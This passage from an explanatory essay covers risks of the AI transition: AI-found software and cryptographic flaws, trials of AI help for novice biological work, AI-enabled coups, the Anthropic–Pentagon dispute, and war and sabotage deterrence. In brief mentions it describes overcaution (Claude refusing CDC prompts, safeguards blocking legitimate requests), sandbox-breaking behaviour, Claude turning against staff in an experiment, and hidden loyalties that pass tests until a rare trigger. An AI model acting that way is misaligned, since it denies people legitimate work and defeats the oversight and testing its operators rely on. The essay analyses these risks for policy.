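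The figure of 217 is certainly too low. VulnCheck itself traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, twice as many as the list marks as fixed. Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, so the list evidently misses many of the fixes partners made to their own software. Businesses also used a weaker Anthropic model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this went quickly because the businesses were repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

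The volunteers are so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic then ran short of reviewers too. By October it had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, and it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had agreed to take them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a program for transferring data, went through 34 reports from Anthropic. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were minor, and nine were still to be assessed. That is far worse than the 91% in May, though one project is a small sample, and curl's maintainers had presumably already found most of the easy flaws.

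VulnCheck finds it reassuring that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities. This suggests that the flaws were less useful to criminals than the publicity implied. But it is weak evidence about the thousands of flaws that remain unpublished and unfixed, because people mostly hear about a flaw when someone repairs it. Criminals also did not have Mythos during those months.

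Attackers may have had tools nearly as good as Mythos. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. He also thinks there is "something fishy" about the patching data, and objects that Anthropic won't publish the details. External testers disagree with him about the model. The UK institute found that Mythos was the first to complete both of its simulated multistep attacks. But if Schneier is right, the danger is no smaller, because attackers had comparable tools from the beginning and defenders never had much of a head start.

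### How long a company can hold back

In its May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level models safely, but it released one eighteen days later. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the public version, Fable 5, passes certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model. Selected defenders got Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. The safeguards may have improved a great deal in those eighteen days, or they may have been nearly ready in May. Either way, defenders had exclusive access to the model for about two months.

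Safeguards like these also hinder legitimate work. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the November version of Fable blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. If Anthropic is right, the earlier version refused many people for no benefit.

The US government was even less consistent. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and barred OpenAI from releasing its latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of June. A ban on all access keeps the model from defenders as well as attackers, so the adaptation buffer runs down without anyone becoming better prepared.

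OpenAI faced the same decision in August. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties its safeguards to what its models can do, has a "Critical" level for computer security. A model reaches it in either of two ways:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

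On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Earlier models had reached only the level below. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 18 August, added that the company had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. It estimated that monitoring its models used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work itself required. (Part of the reason was a separate security incident involving the company Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part.)

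On 3 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and released the model to the public the same day. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach that level. Public users do not get everything it can do. OpenAI had said that the most advanced security work would go first to a group of testers and then to defenders.

Less than four weeks passed between the warning and the release. Both companies worked hard on safeguards in the time they took, and a company that waited much longer would have lost customers to the other. But if the delay of six to seven months holds, anyone will be able to download a model about as capable as Astra by roughly March or April 2027, and no team will be monitoring how people use it.

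In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed a public letter urging action on cyber defence. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that they hope people will use "the defenders' window" to repair weaknesses that have built up over years. They also predicted more attacks, and more complicated ones, within months.

### Weaknesses in encryption

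Fixing a flaw in one program is simpler than replacing the mathematics that most programs share. Public-key cryptography protects online banking, private messages and software updates, and it depends on certain problems being too hard for any computer to solve. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company had independently found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

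Nobody has broken the encryption, but *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. It also reports that the US government asked them to pause the research, partly for fear that China would steal it. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, disputes this account.

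Mathematicians have already designed a replacement, "post-quantum" cryptography, to withstand quantum computers. It rests on different mathematical problems, so the weaknesses don't affect it. Defenders therefore know what to do, but not how long it will take. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the middle of 2027. An executive order earlier in 2026 brought the deadline for the whole US government forward from 2035 to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Some old equipment cannot run the new software, so its owners will have to replace or isolate it.

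If a hostile state needed a year to repeat the discovery and another to build an attack, it would be ready at the end of 2028, and some federal systems could remain exposed for a year or more. Those numbers are guesses. An attack might take much longer, or the weaknesses might never lead to a practical one. But the calculation leaves out the worst part, which is that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, according to an NSA advisory quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Even if every computer switched to new encryption tomorrow, it wouldn't protect the messages they have already copied.

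The replacement is also open to some doubt. Anthropic separately published results that slightly weaken the mathematics behind two of the new standards. It said there was no practical attack, but that it was "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. Otto connects these papers to the NSA's warning, but the joint statement says the two are unrelated.

People also need time to check such results. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post on attacks that AI had found by July, explains that a complete attack is easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret key. It is much harder to verify a claim that an attack is only somewhat faster than previous ones. Even a machine-checked proof may prove the wrong statement, and noticing this often takes a human expert.

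### Can AI help a novice make a biological weapon?

A machine can carry out a cyberattack by itself, but a biological attack still requires a person to do laboratory work, and the evidence on whether AI helps with that work is less clear.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes one of the first controlled trials. Fifty biologists with doctorates and fifty students answered questions about the stages of making a biological threat. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

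Two trials from February 2026 used much better models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biological problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Experts' scores were available for four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models, despite the safeguards.

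Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how AI assistance affects novices' performance in hands-on laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups, one with AI and one with only the internet. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together stand in for part of the work of making a virus.

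| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The first row, the trial's main outcome, shows no benefit. But the percentages represent only four successes in one group and five in the other, so a trial of this size would probably not have detected even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

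The trials agree fairly well if AI now supplies most of the knowledge a novice lacks but much less of the manual skill. The need for manual skill gives some protection, and it is a better reason for calm than the models' refusals, which did not stop many people in the first trial. This protection may not last, and because the participants used models from mid-2025, which are now far out of date, the trials can't show what a novice could do with the models of late 2026. Amodei was less reassuring in January, when he wrote that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested its models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas.

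Both 2026 trials studied novices. A machine that supplies knowledge could help a trained biologist more, because a biologist already has the manual skill. There are far fewer trained biologists than novices, and presumably very few of them want to kill anyone, but one who did would be enough for an attack.

### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

People usually reply that every ability on this list also helps defenders, who can get it first. In computer security this is a strong argument. Defenders own the code, so they can search it for flaws before releasing it. They can send a repair to millions of machines at once, and a flaw stays fixed once repaired. If software contains a limited number of flaws that machines can find, early access lets defenders find and fix them all, and Anthropic expects this to eventually make software much safer than it is today.

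But a stronger model finds flaws that a weaker one missed, so the supply of flaws may not run out until models stop improving, and during the transition they are improving fast. Defenders also have to repair nearly every flaw, because an attacker may need only one. So far, the advantage seems to depend on who has to make the repair. Mozilla and the large companies seem to be gaining on attackers. Volunteers with a few hours a week, and hospitals with equipment that no longer gets updates, are probably falling behind.

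Machines could do more of the repairs, as they already do for some businesses. That would help a good deal if maintainers were willing to accept changes they had not fully checked. Most are not, which is understandable after 19 false alarms out of 34.

Biology favours attackers more than software does, because nobody can send an update to human bodies. Moderna designed its COVID vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise it until December, because testing and manufacturing a vaccine take months. AI speeds up the design step most, but that step was already quick. Attackers also have less to manufacture, because a pathogen copies itself. The need for laboratory work holds back novices, but it slows vaccine makers too.

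Some defences work against almost any pathogen, so we know what to build before an attack happens. Examples include better air filters and stockpiles of good masks. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can also screen their orders, and Amodei wants governments to require this. These measures don't need superhuman intelligence, but they do need factories, money and several years of installation, so an adaptation buffer of six or seven months is much too short. To be ready in time, governments would have to start before there was evidence that any model could help a novice succeed.

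## Could a small group use obedient machines to take power?

Governments would have to organise most of these defences, but the people who run a government or an AI company could also turn its machines on the country's citizens. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), published by Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy, without any machine disobeying.

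Rulers have always needed other people to cooperate. In March 1920 soldiers captured Berlin for Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, and the regular army declined to fight them. But civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, workers went on strike, and he fled within a week. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops into Beijing against protesters, so the leadership arrested him and sent other commanders.

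The fewer people a plot needs, the less likely it is that one of them will stop it. Suppose each helper independently has a 5% chance of exposing the plot or refusing in a way that stops it. The chance that nobody does is about 0.6% with 100 helpers (0.95^100), 60% with ten, and 86% with three. These figures are only illustrative, because real people watch what others do, so both refusal and obedience can spread. But a plotter who can replace most of the helpers with machines clearly has better odds.

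Better control makes this danger worse, because it makes machines more dependable for plotters as well as for honest operators. Someone planning a coup with unreliable machines would have to worry that the machines might blunder or report the plot. The machines might also keep the power for themselves, as a reader pointed out in a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*.

### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

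Davidson and his co-authors describe three routes to a coup. In the simplest, a head of state or a military commander replaces human staff with machines loyal only to that leader. Little of this has to be secret, because an army's chain of command already leads to one person. Human soldiers might refuse to attack a crowd out of conscience or because they have relatives in it, but the machines would have neither reason to refuse.

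The leaders of an AI project could instead build machines that seem to serve their customers but secretly serve the leaders. For example, a military robot could pass its security tests and later carry out a coup. The leaders would have perfect control of the robot, while their customers wrongly believed they controlled it.

Hidden loyalties could be hard to find because buyers mostly test a model by watching what it does. The Pentagon, for instance, tests new versions of Claude with prompts that imitate real work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These tests should catch a model that is incompetent or generally biased, but they would probably miss one that behaved well until it received a rare signal.

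The third route is exclusive access, in which a few senior people in a company or government keep the strongest models to themselves and use them for weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They gain influence in steps, some perhaps legal, until they are strong enough to stage a coup. They don't need to corrupt anyone else's machines if their own are far enough ahead.

### How a president or a chief executive might do it

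An elected president might take power like this:

1. The government gives machines more and more work in the army, the police and the intelligence services, because they are cheap and because rival states are doing the same.
2. The machines follow any order that the president's own lawyers have approved.
3. Soldiers and officials retire, and the government does not replace them.
4. The president loses an election, declares an emergency and orders the machines to keep the government running and the opposition off the streets.
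5. Some of the remaining officials resign in protest. Machines take over their work the same afternoon, and when a court rules against the president, nobody is left to enforce the ruling.

The first three steps may all be lawful, and an honest president might take them for good reasons. By the time anyone can tell an honest president from one who is trying to take power, most of the people who could have refused to help are gone.

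A company's chief executive has no army, so a plot to take power would have to start in the company's laboratory. Once machines do nearly all of the research, few employees understand everything that goes into a new model. The chief executive could then have the research machines build a hidden loyalty into the next model, which would help pass it on to its successors. Banks, ministries and eventually the armed forces would buy these models, while the chief executive used a stronger, unreleased one to plan and to win political allies. In a crisis, the government would discover that its machines obey the chief executive.

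This second plot seems harder to carry out. The loyalty would have to survive every customer's tests and any further training, and one copy that acted too early could expose it. The president's plot needs much less secrecy but more machines that can use force.

### Why the transition matters

Before the transition, machines cannot replace enough people for either plot to work. After it, other groups may have equally capable machines and lawmakers may have had time to respond, but if the plotters have already won, their regime could be permanent. During the transition, a small lead can give a developer a large advantage. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of the next. If AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, the leader's software is twice as efficient as its rival's. If progress speeds up to a doubling every month, a six-month lead makes it 64 times as efficient.

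A fast takeoff could give a few people a secret advantage, since the leading developer would not have to release its best model. Rivals might still shorten that lead, and being more efficient is not the same as having power.

The law is also still written for governments that employ people. Soldiers swear oaths, courts can punish them for carrying out plainly illegal orders, and some laws protect officials who report wrongdoing. None of these safeguards has any obvious effect on a machine. Stefan Torges, in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, also from Forethought, expects governments to use frontier models in the areas where their power is already least checked, such as policing, surveillance and the military. He argues that companies can't police those uses and that legislatures largely can't see them.

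### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested who may set limits on an obedient machine. The dispute began over a contract and was not close to a coup.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a machine could select and attack targets by itself. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

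Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. His point about surveillance is closely related to the fear of coups. Watching everybody used to take more analysts than a government could hire, and that shortage protected privacy even where the law did not.

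The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military fights. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, said Anthropic had wanted officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also warned that the company might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. Whatever one thinks of how the Pentagon acted on this concern, it is serious, because a chief executive who could switch off an army's machines would have the sort of power that Davidson and his co-authors fear.

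On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation in early March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

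Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The table compares the decision in California with the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Legal definition of the risk | sabotage or similar interference by "an adversary" | sabotage or similar interference by "any person" |
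| Winner | Anthropic | the Pentagon |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | yes, for criticising the government | no, the issue was a contract term |
| View of the security risk | no sound basis for expecting sabotage | "ample support" for the Pentagon's fears |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or change a model after delivering it. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The majority in Washington stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. In one fairly harmless case in 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

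Both descriptions can be true, because a company can decide how a model behaves and then lose all access to the finished model. It also decides again whenever the customer needs a new version. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, raised this at the hearing in May, remarking that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

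Anthropic's lawyer said that the government could simply not buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. The courts disagreed about whether the government could punish Anthropic, but neither gave a company the right to impose limits that a government won't accept. The majority in Washington said that balancing the risks was for "the President and the Secretary of War" (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). That is an ordinary view of military procurement, but it offers little protection if the president is the person planning a coup, unless Congress passes limits of its own.

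The case is not over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argues the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

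### What stands in a plotter's way

One reason for doubt is that taking power requires physical work. Data centres need electricity and repairs, and somebody has to control the streets. Robots that can fold laundry, which Erdil expects in 2027, would be of little use as soldiers. A company's chief executive would therefore need either human soldiers or hidden control of a state's weapons. A president already has an army, and drones and missiles don't require robots that can walk. The D.C. Circuit describes how Claude could be set up to identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack had been met, and launch a strike. Even so, holding a hostile capital for weeks would take a lot of people in 2026.

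Rival developers are another obstacle. If several companies had machines of similar ability, a plotter's machines would face the others', and competitors would have good reason to look for hidden loyalties in each other's products. This protection is fairly good at present. It would weaken if one company's machines began rapidly improving their own software, or if a government merged the leading projects for security.

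Employees may also expose an attempt to take power. Staff of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor, which shows that some employees are willing to take a public stand. But they can only expose what they know about, and they will know less as machines take over the research. A company that wanted to preserve this check would have to keep people involved in training even when their involvement slowed it down.

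Courts can act against a government, as Lin did. She issued her first ruling for Anthropic on 26 March, within a month of the ban, but her final judgment took until the end of August. A week later Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). He was not necessarily defying the court, since the designation under the other law was still in force. Six months is quick for an ordinary dispute, but a coup could be over in a weekend. Judges also rely on other people to carry out their orders.

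Together, these obstacles make a coup by machines alone look unlikely with the technology of 2026. It is easier to imagine a coup in which machines reduce the number of human helpers needed from thousands to dozens, and this could become feasible well before robots can replace infantry. Nobody has a good way to estimate its probability.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Many armies require soldiers to disobey plainly unlawful orders, and developers could train machines to do the same. This would restore some of the check that human staff provide, but the machines would no longer do everything their operators intend. Less obedience is lost if a machine only refuses openly and still lets people correct it or switch it off. A machine that sabotaged its operators whenever it suspected a coup would be completely out of their control.

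But if people can correct the machine, a plotter can too. The machine's refusals will not long delay a president who can order engineers to retrain it, though the engineers might refuse, and retraining takes time and leaves records. The remedy does even less against a chief executive who controls the training from the start. It works best when one organisation trains the machine and another gives it orders.

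Somebody also has to decide what counts as unlawful. Suppose a president declares an emergency, government lawyers approve it, and a judge suspends it in the middle of the night. Soldiers would find that difficult too, but they might disagree with one another, while thousands of copies of one model would probably all reach the same conclusion. A plotter could also forge a court order, and a foreign enemy could try to persuade an army's machines that its lawful orders were part of a coup. Claude has already turned against Anthropic's staff in an experiment because of false information. Davidson's *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, also published by Forethought, collects scenarios in which the aims of such a design conflict. Davidson thinks some of them may arise within ten years.

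Most of these problems are manageable if the machine refuses only in flagrant cases, such as an order to arrest the members of a parliament. That rule is compatible, at least in principle, with the Pentagon's demand, which covered only *lawful* uses. But the majority on the appeals court treated Claude's past refusals as evidence of a risk. Hegseth had also told Anthropic that none of his many other suppliers had raised its concerns. A single company that trains its models to refuse may lose the contract, so the rule would probably have to be a law that applied to every supplier.

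The rule about refusals may be worth settling early, since whatever rule is chosen, good or bad, might carry over to much more capable models. James Tillman argues in *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, another Forethought paper, that choices about how models behave tend to persist because developers reuse their training data and procedures, and users get used to the result.

### Shared access and outside inspection

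Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want AI projects to share their strongest models with several parties, so that no small group has sole access to them. If a parliament, the courts and independent auditors had models as good as the president's, they could check the president's claims and look for signs of a plot. But wider access also makes misuse and theft easier. Projects could avoid most of that added risk by giving a few hundred vetted people supervised access instead of publishing the models for anyone to download.

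Another recommendation is that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's machines would not affect every system. But a government with several suppliers can also drop one that objects on ethical grounds, as the Pentagon did. The policy would therefore make it slightly easier for a president to use AI to seize power.

Outside inspectors could look for hidden loyalties in the data and instructions that go into a model, where they may be easier to find than in its answers. That takes much deeper access than companies usually allow. METR's terms at Anthropic let the company refuse individual requests, which would hardly work for inspectors looking for a plot by the company's own leaders. Those inspectors would need a legal right to see the training records and to report to somebody outside the company.

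Inspecting governments is harder because so much of what they do is secret. Torges suggests laws on how governments may use AI, oversight of one branch by another, and published rules of behaviour for models built for the state. Some of the records inspectors would need may already exist. According to the California district court, the version of Claude that the Pentagon used gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores. A congressional committee with security clearance could ask for the scores.

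## Could the transition lead rival states to war?

States cannot compel a rival to hand over its records, so they mostly have to guess how capable its machines are. If the rival becomes stronger, no court can make it keep its promises. Political scientists explained how these two problems can lead to war long before anyone applied the idea to AI.

### Attacking before it is too late

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational governments should always be able to find a settlement that they both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fail. One reason is that governments gain by hiding or exaggerating their strength when they bargain. Another is the commitment problem, which arises when a state can't bind itself to keep a deal that it will later have good reason to break.

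Suppose state A is about to go through its transition, state B is not, and they are in dispute over something worth 1. If they fought today, each would win it with probability 0.5 and lose 0.1 in the fighting, whoever won, so fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to B. After A's transition, B would win with probability 0.2. A could then expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war, so it would concede at most 0.3. B gets 0.4 by attacking now and at most 0.3 by waiting, so it attacks.

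Both states would have preferred a permanent even split, which would give each 0.5 instead of 0.4. A could offer this sincerely, and B could believe A was sincere, but nothing would hold A to 0.5 once it could get 0.7 by fighting. As Fearon stresses, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. B need not expect A to invade, and neither state in the example misjudges anything.

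B attacks because its chance of winning is about to fall by 0.3, which is more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, 0.2. If each side's losses were more than 0.15, B would do better to wait.

The example also ignores the time before A's transition. In Fearon's full model, A can offer B generous terms while A is still weak. Suppose A lets B have everything until the transition and 0.3 afterwards. B then prefers peace if the period before the transition makes up more than a seventh of the total value of the future. For a government that discounts the future by 5% a year, that period must last a little over three years. If A can hand over only 0.6 in the meantime, it must last more than eight. A faster takeoff leaves less time to make such concessions, which makes this kind of war more likely even if nobody panics.

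A could also give away some of its new strength, for instance by sharing chips or models. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory used to let their rivals take some too.

He uses 1914 to show the strength and limits of the argument. German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and Russia could not credibly promise to stay out of the Balkans once it was stronger. But they also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, so the fear of decline probably made them more willing to risk a war but was not enough to cause one. *War Is in the Error Term* argues more generally that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance decides which disputes end in fighting.

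A large advantage in striking first creates a similar problem, and Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism behind both. If whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.65, each side can expect 0.55 from a surprise attack, and no division of 1 gives both that much. Cyberattacks that work only while the victim is unaware of a flaw could create this temptation to strike first. They also make it hard for a state to prove its strength, since demonstrating such an attack shows its rival what to repair. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to AI and argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence, mostly because of the commitment problem.

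### Rivals who cut corners

Rivalry can also do harm without a war, if states or companies skip precautions to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how much they would skip. Each of n teams has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of care, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest score, ability minus care, wins the race. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

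If the teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that reduces its care by a tiny amount ε raises that chance by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at complete care if this comes to more than 1. More rivals and more enmity therefore mean less care. The table applies the paper's formulas with μ = 2, so that differences in ability can matter up to twice as much as cutting corners.

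| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if nobody knows any team's ability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of the teams' abilities is dangerous because a team that knows it is weak skimps on safety to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to do the same. But when enmity is low and ability matters less (a smaller μ), full knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own ability. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own.

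The "disaster" in the paper partly means machines escaping control, but it could equally be the theft of a badly guarded model or the release of one that helps terrorists. The paper's assumption of a single race with a single prize is harder to accept. Real developers release models every few weeks and can recover from coming second, which should make them more careful than the table suggests, unless one of them expects a fast takeoff.

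Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about whether racing leads to conflict. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, argues that competition already makes companies cut corners and that the consequences will get worse as machines improve. The political scientist Sarah Kreps worries more about a long period of uncertainty in which governments misjudge each other, and thinks a faster and more open race could be safer.

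Kreps has a point about misjudgment, which is one of Fearon's two causes of war. But the preventive war in the example above happens without misjudgment, and a faster transition makes such a war harder to avoid. Openness could prevent a war that starts from a false estimate, but it could also encourage the carelessness in the race model. Inspectors who could also enforce a minimum level of care might prevent both, but the model doesn't include them.

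### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that feared falling behind could sabotage its rival's machines instead of starting a war. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, proposed with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang that states turn this threat into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under this system, a state would hold back from seeking dominance through AI because it would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded.

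The attacks would come in steps, so that the target had a chance to stop:

1. covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run
2. open cyberattacks
3. physical attacks on data centres
4. attacks on things unrelated to AI

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states will be tempted to sabotage rivals' AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it, and that rules would make this less chaotic. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, and most laboratories have poor security. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be a rival using a huge number of machines to do AI research without people. Hendrycks and Khoja compare such sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, rather than to nuclear retaliation. In terms of Fearon's example, B would try to prevent its chances from falling, with much less damage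 than a war would cause.

The first practical difficulty is detecting the proposed trigger. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, objects that nobody could monitor it from abroad. The evidence since then supports this objection. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could only roughly estimate the company's acceleration, and a foreign spy would presumably know less. Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections to provide the missing information, and suggest that the threat of sabotage could persuade states to accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs to see its rival's progress before it can credibly threaten sabotage.

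There is also no obvious moment to attack. If the share of research that machines do rises a little each month, each increase looks too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact line. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested it. That is a fair answer, but a power cut is easier to notice than a small increase in the machines' share of research. Wildeford similarly argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line.

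Sabotage might not achieve much either. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. A developer can restore an earlier saved copy if a training run is spoiled. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that slowing a rival and forcing it to spend money on protection would be useful even if the rival's project survived. This is true, but a delay helps the attacker only if it catches up, and the side that is behind won't catch up if both sabotage each other equally.

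The worst problem is escalation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that mutual sabotage may be the default outcome, and that it would be stable only if each side could see and damage the other's projects. As states protect their machines better against hackers, milder options such as cyberattacks disappear. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that deterrence would then depend on threatening missile attacks. Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, expects each government to watch the other with near-paranoia, ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence.

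Hendrycks and Khoja say these are dangers of any race to superintelligence and not of their proposal. They are partly right, since a frightened state could attack a data centre without having a doctrine for doing so. But a published doctrine might make such an attack seem normal, and officials who have prepared to carry one out may find it easier to recommend.

Mazarr would rather have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and make their societies hard to damage. His argument depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that there is no single moment when one side faces defeat. Progress looks uneven so far, since models are still bad at designing useful evaluations. Whether it will be gradual is less certain now that progress at one leading company has roughly doubled.

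### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

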